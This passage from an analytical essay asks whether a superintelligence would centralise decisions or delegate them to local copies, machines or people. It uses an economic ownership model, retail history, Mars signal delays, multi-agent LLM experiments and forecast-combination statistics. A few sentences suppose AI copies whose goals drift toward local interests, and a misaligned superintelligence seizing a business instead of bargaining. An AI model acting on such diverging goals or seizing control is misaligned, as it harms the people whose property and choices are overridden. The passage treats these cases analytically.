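A headquarters may have access to all the relevant information and still be unable to process it in time. The third proposition therefore has N managers and a headquarters that can process at most K of their assets. Under central ownership, only those K assets receive the coordination gain. If the managers are alike, central ownership wins when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

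The factor N/K is the penalty for owning more than headquarters can handle. The rest of the expression comes from the managers' motivation, as in the first proposition, and the whole condition reduces to λ > 1 + 3α when N and K are both 2. With ten cafés, the thresholds are:

| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | Threshold for λ if α = 0.3 | Threshold for λ if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.67 | 19.78 |
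| 2 | 6.83 | 9.89 |
| 5 | 2.73 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 1.98 |

When α is 0.3, a headquarters that can handle five cafés has to make each manager's effort about 2.73 times as valuable before the condition guarantees that central ownership is better. If it can handle all ten, 1.37 times is enough. Extra intelligence affects the result mainly by raising K, and the threshold stops falling once K reaches N. With thousands of managers, that minimum is close to 1 + α, or 1.3 here. Even a superintelligence with unlimited processing capacity would face this minimum, which is above 1 only because managers work harder for themselves.

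This condition is also sufficient but not necessary, and its argument is less direct than the first. With two managers, meeting the condition strengthens everybody's incentives. But with ten managers and K = 5, the five whose cafés headquarters neglects have weaker incentives than they would as owners, so the result depends on adding up gains and losses across managers. The model also assumes λ is the same whether headquarters coordinates two cafés or ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest reading λ as a lower bound on the gain.

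The formula compares central ownership of every café with local ownership of every café, but a headquarters that could handle only five might keep five and leave the rest to their managers. The workshop slides describe this kind of gradual shift, in which more of the local knowledge moves to the centre as K increases. A superintelligence would probably take over decisions gradually too, starting with those where it gained most from coordination.

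### Cookies, Walmart and market shares

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from American shops. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples, based on forecasts of customer traffic. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make one.

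Walmart started linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 a system automatically generated replenishment orders for each store. Central managers decided what each store would stock and how much, and negotiated directly with manufacturers.

Retailing has also become more concentrated. The four largest firms' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow more in sales than in staff.

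The two company cases are better evidence for the model than the market shares, because in both, headquarters took particular decisions away from store managers. A retailer can grow without centralizing decisions, and it may grow for reasons unrelated to information, such as cheaper supplies. But Mrs. Fields sold a narrow range of standard products, which made its stores unusually easy to run from a distance. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that the trends "are not necessarily predictive" of what more powerful AI will do.

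These cases support only the claim that better information systems can make local discretion less valuable, even while people remain at the top. At Walmart, decisions moved from store managers to managers at headquarters, so the cases offer little evidence about whether a superintelligence at the centre would want people anywhere in the system. They do offer evidence against assuming that a more capable centre will delegate more.

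### Distance, broken links and surprises

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why even an economy run entirely by AI might leave some decisions to local machines. The most basic is that signals take time to travel. Trading firms place their computers close to the exchange for this reason, and a drone in combat may have to react within milliseconds.

Among places where machines already work, Mars is the extreme case of signal delay. SERC's *Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations*, a teaching exercise, puts the shortest one-way trip for a signal at 4.3 minutes and the full exchange at between about eight and a half and 45 minutes. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, NASA engineers McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculate a maximum one-way delay of about 22 minutes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the round trip as about 4.3 to 21 minutes, but those figures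 are close to the one-way delay. With delays this long, a fault on a Mars spacecraft can do a great deal of damage before anyone on Earth knows about it.

NASA's Perseverance rover shows how central planning and local decisions can work together. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that a generative AI system planned two of the rover's drives in December 2025. The system used images taken from orbit to choose a series of waypoints, and engineers checked the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them to Mars. The rover itself made the choices that could not wait for instructions from Earth. On the longer drive, which covered 246 metres, it chose between possible paths, according to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.

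Faster thinking would not shorten these delays, and it would make them longer relative to the time each thought takes. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, argues that computers can still become many orders of magnitude faster, whereas communication already runs close to the speed of light. Light travels only about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a very fast computer has to be very small. In a large system running at such speeds, distant parts cannot exchange information between one processing step and the next.

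To a very fast mind, communication across the Earth would seem slow. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's description of a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human brain, which could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. To that mind, the 67 milliseconds that light needs to reach the far side of the Earth would feel like about 11 minutes. At a million times human speed, it would feel like almost 19 hours. Such a mind could do a lot of useful thinking locally in the time it took to ask a distant centre for advice.

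But delay matters only when the situation changes before an answer can arrive. A freight train at 100 kilometres an hour moves less than two metres in 67 milliseconds, however long that feels to the planner, so a computer on another continent could still set its timetable. Sandberg similarly notes that physical equipment responds slowly compared with a fast controller. Local control would matter more where other fast machines were acting at the same time, as in financial trading. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson accept in their slides that physics requires some decentralisation but think the economy "could still be vastly more centralized than today".

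Links between units can also fail. McBrayer and colleagues explain that the Sun comes between Earth and Mars about every 26 months and disrupts radio signals. Every crewed mission they studied would face one disruption of two to three weeks. A relay spacecraft could send signals around the Sun, but this longer route would add about five minutes to the one-way delay. Without a relay, a unit on Mars needs authority to act for weeks at a time. On Earth, a hospital or power station that may lose its connection needs similar authority, even if it normally follows instructions from elsewhere.

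The last reason to leave decisions to others is that some events are unforeseen. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that even machines cannot write contracts that cover every situation, partly because machines create new situations. Local agents may then need authority over whatever the contracts leave out. This argument is weaker when local agents can reach the centre. A warehouse robot that finds a hole in the floor can report it and wait, and a superintelligence can then decide what to do, even if it did not foresee the hole. The robot needs its own authority if waiting is dangerous, or if reporting everything relevant would take too long.

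### Copies have less need of motivation

Hayek wanted local people to decide because much of their knowledge would otherwise go unused. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, however, the managers' knowledge is used under either form of ownership, because the managers and headquarters end up working together. Central ownership does worse in the second proposition only because the managers put less effort into acquiring that knowledge when they cannot profit from it on their own.

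If a local unit is a copy of the superintelligence and wants exactly what the centre wants, it has no reason to hold back effort, whoever owns the café. It would invest until the burden of further effort outweighed what that effort added to the total. The α terms, which represent the pull of self-interest, would then drop out of the comparison. The superintelligence could leave a decision to a copy because the copy was closer or less busy, and take the decision back later without discouraging the copy.

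Economists call a group with a shared goal but different information a team. Shalizi's note cites a result by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont that a two-person team does better with a centralised structure if one member has much better information and poor coordination does a lot of harm. So a shared goal removes the problem of motivation but doesn't settle who should decide. If a copy of the superintelligence at a port sees a crane starting to fall, it has better information than the centre about what to do in the next second, but the centre may have better information about where to send the ships afterwards.

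Copies' goals might diverge over time. A copy that has run a port for years could learn to value the port's success above the wider system's, particularly if its training rewarded it for the port's results. The specialised machines in Genewein and colleagues' market-like society might have different goals from the start. A superintelligence would then face the same problem with its machines as the café chain, and might have to give them something like ownership. It could also try to correct their goals, which the model doesn't allow.

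### Giving decisions to people

People are closer to the model's managers, because they have their own interests and can choose how hard to work. A café manager may talk to her customers more, and remember more of what they tell her, if she profits from knowing them. If a superintelligence needs this kind of knowledge and cannot get it another way, letting her own the café could produce more than giving her instructions.

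The size of this benefit depends on α. In the second proposition, ownership adds αv/2 to the manager's reward, so it motivates her very little if she could achieve almost nothing without the machine. Suppose her café needs the superintelligence to order food, set prices and deal with suppliers that are also machines. She may own the building and still have no useful alternative to accepting the superintelligence's terms. As people came to depend more on a superintelligence, ownership would motivate them less.

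A superintelligence might also find other ways to motivate people. In the model, contracts cannot specify effort, but a machine that observed the café closely could pay the manager for useful conversations or returning customers. She might still withhold an idea that the machine could take without paying her.

Even when local ownership produces the larger total, it may leave less for headquarters. Take the two-party version from the slides, in which the parties split equally whatever they gain by working together. Suppose that they produce $120 if the entrepreneur owns the business and $100 if headquarters does, ignoring the cost of effort. As owner, the entrepreneur could earn $60 alone. Without ownership she could earn nothing alone, and headquarters can earn nothing without her in either case. The shares are then:

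- entrepreneur owns: $90 for her and $30 for headquarters
- headquarters owns: $50 for her and $50 for headquarters

Headquarters prefers to own the business even though the total is $20 smaller. She could solve this by paying headquarters between $20 and $40 for it in advance, which would leave both of them at least as well off. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the parties choose ownership cooperatively. A misaligned superintelligence that could simply take the business would not need to bargain, and it might accept a smaller total to get a larger share. An aligned one would count her $90 as a benefit.

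Delays and lost connections are much weaker reasons to include people, since local machines react faster. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list human advantages in reading faces, handling objects and dealing with rare cases, but say that relying on these advantages conflicts with their assumption that AI matches people at all cognitive work. It conflicts even more with the definition of a superintelligence. A person might still be the best choice in a remote place where somebody already lives and no suitable machine has arrived. On a mountain farm that loses its connection every winter, the farmer could decide when to move the animals, but only until a machine on the farm could make that decision better or more cheaply.

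A person might wait longer before handing the machine a decision about planting an orchard if it depended on family plans she did not want to share. A copy of the machine with the same goals as the centre would have no reason to withhold anything from it.

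## Do groups of AI agents decide better than a single AI?

Copies of one AI model already divide up work and report to one another, so researchers can test some of economic theory's predictions about central and local decisions. The results are evidence about the second step of the argument, that decentralised organisation is best for some decisions. However, the models tested are far weaker than a superintelligence, and most of the tests measure whether a group completes a task, which depends only partly on how well it makes decisions.

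### Three ways to organise one task

An AI agent is usually a language model working in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search, reads the result and chooses again. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and exchange messages. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the example of finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

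A single agent would look up one company, note the names and move on to the next. Everything it reads takes up space in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. By the fortieth company, the window may be full of web pages about the first thirty-nine.

In Anthropic's system, a lead agent splits the list among helpers. They search at the same time, each with its own context window, and send back only what they found. The lead agent combines the results and can start more helpers if names are missing. Anthropic reports that this system found the board members, while a single agent searched slowly and failed.

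The agents could also work as equals. Each might draw up a list, read everybody else's, and argue about any names that didn't match until the group agreed or voted. If one agent had relied on an old annual report, the others would probably correct it. But every agent has to read what all the others write, so the total reading grows quickly with the size of the group.

The context window limits a lead agent much as K, the number of cafés that headquarters can handle, limits headquarters in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. A lead agent that cannot fit forty companies' web pages in its context window has a reason to leave most of the reading to other agents. But it then sees only their summaries, which may leave out something it needed.

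### Which tasks gain and which lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. One kind had a coordinator, one consisted of equals who debated, and a hybrid combined the two. In the fourth, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together without checking them. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, which gave 260 combinations after they left out one discontinued model on two of the sets. All the teams had the same tools and instructions as the single agent. The average success rates on five of the sets were:

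| Task | One agent | Coordinator with helpers | Equals who debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work with many software tools | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

On the sixth set, which involved typing commands into a computer, a coordinator reduced the success rate from 34% to 28%. Across all the tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse.

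The financial tasks were easy to divide among agents. One agent could read the news about a company while another went through its official filings and a third studied its operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent working through the sources one by one tended to cover too few of them.

Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between the agents used up effort that a single agent could have spent on the task.

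Kim, Gu and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. If so, better models would have less use for teams. The rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks, but in office work, where a single agent scored 63%, teams of equals still did better. The effect is also not statistically significant in the researchers' model once they correct for testing many terms at once. Even if the rule is right, whether a single agent passes the 45% mark depends on the difficulty of the tasks as well as on the model. A superintelligence would presumably take on problems that a single copy of it usually failed to solve, and a team might help with those.

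### What goes wrong in groups

In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues examined seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. They found that the systems often did little better than a single agent, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents. In one breakdown, about 42% of the failures came from how people had set up the system, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from agents losing information or making conflicting assumptions, and the rest came from poor checking of the finished work.

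Anthropic saw similar problems in its own system. Early versions started 50 helpers for simple questions. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one helper looked into the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Clearer instructions reduced such mistakes, which suggests that some of the failures came from poor management rather than a limit on what groups can do.

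Discussion can also make a group worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed group attempts in fields including medicine, coding and finance. The groups mainly had trouble correcting mistakes and reaching agreement. Many of these problems appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers, and some groups dropped a correct answer that only a minority supported. Because the study covered only failures, it cannot show how often discussion corrects a group's wrong answer.

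The design of a team affects how errors spread. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These multipliers estimate the extra work caused by mistakes and do not count wrong answers. Across all six sets of tasks, separate agents failed 63% of the time, compared with 53% for a single agent and 54% for a team with a coordinator. A coordinator did reduce some kinds of error. For example, single agents left out a fact established earlier roughly 16% to 25% of the time, and a coordinator cut this to about 8%. But in hybrid teams, where helpers could also message each other directly, mix-ups such as misread messages were several times as common as under a coordinator alone.

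Larger groups also put more effort into communication. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of reasoning turns that teams needed. A single agent took about seven turns on average, and the curve predicts 69 for six agents and 157 for ten. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight. The amount of text measures computing use, so this result doesn't mean that teams of eight built the best applications.

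This overhead arises largely because today's agents write to one another in words. Kim, Gu and colleagues note that models might instead share their internal states directly, which could greatly reduce the overhead of large teams. But a superintelligence whose parts could share that much information could also send it all to one central decision-maker, so more efficient communication would help both a large group of equals and a centralised system.

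### Whether the cost was equal

A team of AI agents may beat a single agent simply because it uses more computing power, which is usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a team led by its Claude Opus 4 model, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic also reports that its multi-agent systems typically use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents use about four times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. In a separate test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in results.

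Anthropic accepts this and says that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. A single agent cannot always make use of more tokens, since its context window fills up and it can only do one thing at a time. So teams can be worth using even though they get less out of each token. This may matter more for a superintelligence, which could have plenty of computing power but little time.

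Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to give every design the same average number of tokens per attempt, and say they did, but their own measurements cast doubt on this. Single agents and coordinated teams succeeded about equally often, so with equal tokens they should have had about the same number of successes per thousand tokens. The reported figures are 67.7 for single agents and 21.5 for coordinated teams, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams' losses in Minecraft are even more striking, and part of their gain in finance may come from using more tokens.

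A 2026 study by Xu and colleagues found that single agents often did as well as teams of agents, or better, at a much lower cost when both had the same tools and retrieved documents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the study.

### A debate inside one model

A single model can get some of the benefits of discussion on its own. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied the text that reasoning models write while working towards an answer. Two of these researchers, James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also co-wrote *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, which draws much of its evidence about internal debate from this study.

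The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models for comparison. They then used another AI model to check the text for signs of conversation. The share of solutions containing both questions and answers to them was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Changes of perspective were also more common, by about 21 points, and longer answers alone did not explain the difference. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on one chemistry problem, the AI judge identified five separate voices, including a sceptical one that repeatedly rechecked assumptions.

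It is hard to say how real these voices are, because nobody can look up who was speaking in a model's reasoning and check the judge's answers. The researchers did test the judge on transcripts of debates between real people, with the speakers' names removed. It matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four.

To test whether conversation improves reasoning, Kim, Lai and colleagues strengthened a pattern of activity linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They tested the model on a number game in which a player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and reversing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

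This is good evidence that the surprise pattern helps, but weaker evidence that conversation in general does. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational patterns raised accuracy only about four percentage points more than strengthening randomly chosen patterns unrelated to conversation. Surprise may help mainly by making the model stop and check its work. The model did check its answers more often when the pattern was stronger, but the researchers attribute only part of the improvement to checking and similar habits.

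Conversation also emerged when the researchers trained a small model on the number game, rewarding it only for correct answers and the right format. Its output began to include self-questioning and conflicting ideas, and by step 120 the judge identified two characters, one methodical and one exploratory, who referred to themselves as "we". In another experiment, the researchers first trained some models on written dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of further training, a model that started with dialogues reached about 38% accuracy, compared with 28% for one that started with monologues. A model with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue group, so dialogue may have sped up learning without raising the accuracy a model could eventually reach. All of this training used small models and fairly simple tasks.

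Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether such reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. For how a superintelligence would organise itself, it matters more whether the voices have separate information and can make separate decisions. They don't, because every voice draws on the same text and the model gives one answer. A helper in Anthropic's system is more independent, since it reads pages that the lead agent never sees and chooses its own searches. The same model can work in both ways, so a superintelligence might work as one mind on a difficult proof and as thousands when surveying every company's board.

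One reason to divide a decision among many minds is that somebody may raise objections. Internal debate weakens that reason, because a single model can learn to object to its own ideas without sending messages to other agents. However, a single model still cannot read forty companies' web pages at once, as a group can.

### Markets inside a computer

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed coordinating software through prices. They called such systems agoric, after the agora, the marketplace of ancient Greek cities. Programs would own and trade resources such as storage and processor time, and pay one another for services. For example, a program that sorts holiday photographs might wait until night, when processor time was cheap, while one that warns of floods would pay the daytime price.

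Miller and Drexler drew on Hayek's argument about local knowledge. A central scheduler may lack information about how urgent each program's work is, but each program can compare its needs with the price. Their proposal shows how a machine could choose decentralised methods for itself.

The agoric system is a design, though, and offers little evidence that a superintelligence would prefer markets. Most ordinary computers still use a central scheduler to allocate processor time. Whoever runs an agoric system decides what the programs may own and can change the rules, so a superintelligence could adopt one without giving up any authority.

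### Superintelligence from many agents

Genewein and colleagues treat groups of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Many human-level systems might combine into fully automated corporations that solve problems none of them could solve alone. This route could work even if individual AI systems stopped improving at about the human level. The groups might be designed deliberately or grow out of a market in AI services, with auctions and prices to coordinate them.

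Central direction could also work better for machines than for people. Large human organisations often need many layers of management because people exchange information slowly. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could literally talk to every employee. They don't expect either markets or central control to prevail in every situation, and they think the useful question is which form of organisation will arise in which.

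In their view, human organisations are collectively intelligent mainly because many people can work in parallel and because people who specialise can achieve things together that a group of similar people could not. Near-identical agents clearly gain from parallel work. Forty copies of a model can read about forty companies in roughly the time one copy needs to read about one. It is unclear whether such copies can also gain something like the benefits of specialisation. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because the agents are the same general-purpose model given different instructions. The gains therefore often come from parallel work.

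Specialisation might become more important. If it saved computing power, a group could use the savings to add members, which would make room for narrower specialists. Genewein and colleagues see arguments on both sides about whether this cycle would matter much for AI. Copies of an AI could also specialise through experience. A copy that had spent months on French tax cases would know things the others didn't, at least until it shared its memories.

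Mixing different models has brought little benefit so far. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web tasks. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams of equals scored about two points higher, largely because of their stronger model. The test was small and covered only one kind of task. The models may also have been too alike, or made too many of the same mistakes, for mixing to help.

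The experiments support the second step more strongly for dividing work than for dividing authority. Several agents do better than one when a task splits into separate parts and involves more information than a single agent can hold. But on the financial tasks, where teams gained most, teams with a coordinator did slightly better than teams without one. Teams without a coordinator did better on web searches and office work, by three or four percentage points. In Anthropic's system, the helpers choose their own searches, but the lead agent decides what to do with the results.

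Larger context windows would let one agent handle more by itself, so some of today's reasons for using teams could disappear. Distance, delay, and problems too large for any single copy would still be reasons to use teams, but a superintelligence could form those teams from other machines. The teams in these experiments consisted entirely of language models, so the results are not evidence for including people.

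## When do people improve the decisions of a more capable machine?

People can help a machine that is better than they are if they are sometimes right where it is wrong. When a decision depends on an estimate, such as how many passengers a new railway line will carry, statistics can show how much help to expect. Researchers have also tested people and AI together on medical diagnosis, forecasting and many other tasks. In a good number of those tests, the AI would have done better alone.

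### How much weight a less accurate estimate deserves

In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out the best way to combine two forecasts of the same quantity. Suppose that a machine and a group of people each estimate the railway's daily passengers, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low on average. The combined estimate is a weighted average of the two. The expected squared error is smallest when the people's estimate gets the weight

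w = (σA² − ρσAσH) / (σA² + σH² − 2ρσAσH)

and the machine's estimate gets the rest. The symbols mean:

- σA is the typical size of the machine's error, measured as a standard deviation.
- σH is the typical size of the people's error.
- ρ is the error correlation, the degree to which the two err in the same direction on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

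The weight is positive only if ρ is smaller than σA/σH. If the people's typical error is twice the machine's, for example, their estimate gets some weight as long as ρ is below 0.5. Less accurate people can therefore still be useful. The Economics Network gives an example with two forecasts whose error variances (the squares of their typical errors) are 2 and 12. The errors tend to be in opposite directions, so the much worse forecast still gets a weight of 0.25, and the combination has an error variance of only 0.77.

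Now suppose the machine's typical error is 1,000 passengers a day and a thousand people each make an estimate with a typical error of 5,000. If their errors were unrelated, the average of their estimates would err by only about 160, and the crowd would easily beat the machine. But people read the same newspapers and make some of the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.1, the average errs by about 1,590, which is worse than the machine. Even the average of a million people's estimates would err by about 1,580, because averaging cannot remove mistakes that everyone shares.

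If the error correlation between this crowd and the machine is 0.2, the crowd's estimate gets a weight of about 0.24. When the machine estimates 20,000 passengers and the crowd estimates 25,000, the best combined estimate is about 21,200. Combining them cuts the error variance by about 16% and the typical error from 1,000 to about 916. Most of this gain comes from asking many people, since one person drawn from the same crowd would get a weight of only about 0.03 and cut the variance by about 2%.

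The crowd's value falls quickly as the machine improves:

| Machine's typical error | Weight on the crowd if ρ = 0.2 | Cut in error variance if ρ = 0.2 | Cut in error variance if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 16% | 28% |
| 500 | 0.04 | 1.4% | 9% |
| 318 | 0 | 0 | 3.8% |
| 200 | −0.01 | 0.6% | 1.6% |

If the machine's error falls below about 318 and ρ stays at 0.2, the weight on the crowd's answer turns negative, so the machine should move slightly away from that answer. With an error of 200, a machine that estimates 20,000 when the crowd estimates 25,000 should lower its estimate to about 19,950. The crowd has probably guessed too high, and since the machine tends to err in the same direction, its own estimate is probably a little too high. People would still supply useful data, but it would be odd to call them advisers.

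The crowd's weight becomes negative only if a shared mistake distorts the crowd's estimate more than the machine's. If an inflated population forecast raises both estimates by the same amount, the weight never falls below zero. An AI that learned from human writing could easily be less distorted than the crowd, since it might pick up a common human error and then correct most of it.

The table also holds ρ fixed as the machine improves, but ρ might change. If the machine stopped making the mistakes it shares with people, ρ would fall and people would remain useful for longer. If it first stopped making the mistakes that people don't make, the shared ones would make up more of its remaining error and ρ would rise.

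### What it costs to ask

Asking people takes time and money. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. A forecast from FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

Suppose the railway company's loss from a bad estimate grows with the square of the error, and the company expects to lose $100,000 if it relies on the machine alone. Asking the crowd would reduce this loss by about $16,000. If the consultation cost $10,000, it would be worthwhile only if a week's delay cost less than $6,000. If the machine's typical error fell by half, the expected loss would drop to $25,000, and asking the crowd would reduce it by only about $340.

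A very fast mind could do a lot to improve its own estimate in that week. But a railway takes years to plan, so the wait might make almost no difference. The machine could also start planning from its own estimate and revise the plan when people's answers came in. Waiting for people is hardest to justify when a decision is urgent and hard to reverse.

### Can diversity beat ability?

Bates and Granger's formula applies to a single number, but many decisions involve a search through possible solutions, such as engine designs. The best-known argument that a varied group can outdo a more able one at such searches comes from Hong and Page (2004), in their paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

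Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets the conditions of their theorem. There are four designs, a, b, c and d, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Three engineers, who might be called Ana, Ben and Cal, each take whatever design they receive and either improve it or leave it alone:

- Ana improves a to b and c to d, but cannot improve b.
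- Ben improves b to c, but cannot improve a or c.
- Cal improves a to b, but cannot improve b or c.

Ana is the best of the three. If every design is an equally likely starting point, she finishes with an average value of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for each of the others. But a team of several Anas would get stuck at b whenever it started from a or b. Ana and Ben together always reach d. For example, starting from a, Ana moves to b, Ben to c, and Ana to d.

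Hong and Page's theorem generalises this result. It assumes that everyone agrees on which solutions are better, that nobody ever makes a solution worse, and that one solver has the best average performance. It also assumes that no solver can find the best solution from every starting point, but that somebody in the population can improve any solution that falls short of the best. Under these conditions, a large enough group drawn at random will beat an equally large group of top performers chosen from a still larger draw. Because the draws allow repeats, the top performers are all copies of the best solver and get stuck at the same solutions.

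They also ran a simulation in which solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver checked three fixed distances ahead, such as 1, 4 and 11 places, and moved whenever it found a higher value. When the distances could be up to 20 places, ten randomly chosen solvers working in turn reached an average of 96.1, compared with 93.5 for the ten best.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both parts of this work. She showed that the theorem is false unless every solution has a different value. Once corrected, she argued, it does little more than restate its assumptions, since a group that can always finish a task will obviously beat a member who cannot. She illustrated this with six solvers, picked by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly select all six solvers, including the best one. The fifty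 best out of 10,000 rolls will be fifty copies of the best solver, and the theorem assumes that fifty copies achieve no more than one.

That assumption is unrealistic for AI agents. Thompson remarked that ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, but copies of a language model can divide the work, as the helpers in Anthropic's research system do when they split up a list of companies. The theorem therefore understates what a team of copies can do on tasks that divide into parts, and is more relevant to tasks where every copy gets stuck at the same point.

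Thompson also argued that the simulation demonstrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew. When she assembled groups with the greatest possible diversity on Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than a typical random group. Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends the original interpretation and replies that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Other work suggests that the result depends heavily on the problem. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, by Grim, Singer and colleagues, found that it is sensitive to how random the values are. When the values are completely random, what a solver learns in one part of the circle doesn't help it elsewhere, so there is little room for expertise. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of the models, concludes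 that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models do not reliably show when.

This work gives little support to the idea that a superintelligence would gain from human diversity. In one run of the simulation, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3, so a randomly chosen team gave up very little ability. The gap between a superintelligence and a person would be far larger. Thompson points out that a solver that checked all 2,000 values would beat any team that did not always find the highest one. The theorem excludes such a solver by assuming that no solver can always find the best solution.

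Some real problems have too many possible solutions for anyone to check them all, and even a superintelligence might get stuck on such a problem. A person who could improve its best solution would then be valuable, even if her average performance were poor. But the theorem assumes that someone can make the improvement, and gives no reason to think it would be a person rather than another machine.

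### When people have the final say

Experiments can show whether people improve on what an AI does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. It distinguished two kinds of success for people working with AI, which are doing better than people alone and doing better than both people alone and AI alone. Here, "complementarity" means the second kind.

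The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than the better of the two by 0.23. The result depended mainly on which side was stronger:

- When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46.
- When the AI was better than people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54.

In one of the experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, but better at classifying pictures of birds. For the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. For the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

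The losses are consistent with Bates and Granger's formula. The best weighted average of two estimates never does worse than the better one, because it can give the other a weight of zero. But in over 95% of the systems in the study, a person received the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, so the formula didn't set the weights. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it. If so, the losses came from giving the final decision to the weaker judge, who may still have had something useful to contribute.

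Neither explanations of the AI's suggestion nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference. Dividing the task in advance, so that people and the AI each did only the parts they were better at, might work better, but only three of the experiments tried this. Their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

These experiments are now old, and most of the AI systems in them were much weaker than current ones. If the pattern still holds, AI now does better alone on many tasks where the combination of people and AI used to do best. That is a reason to be careful about giving people the right to decide where accuracy is the only goal. It is much weaker evidence about whether a machine should ask people for advice.

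### Physicians and language models

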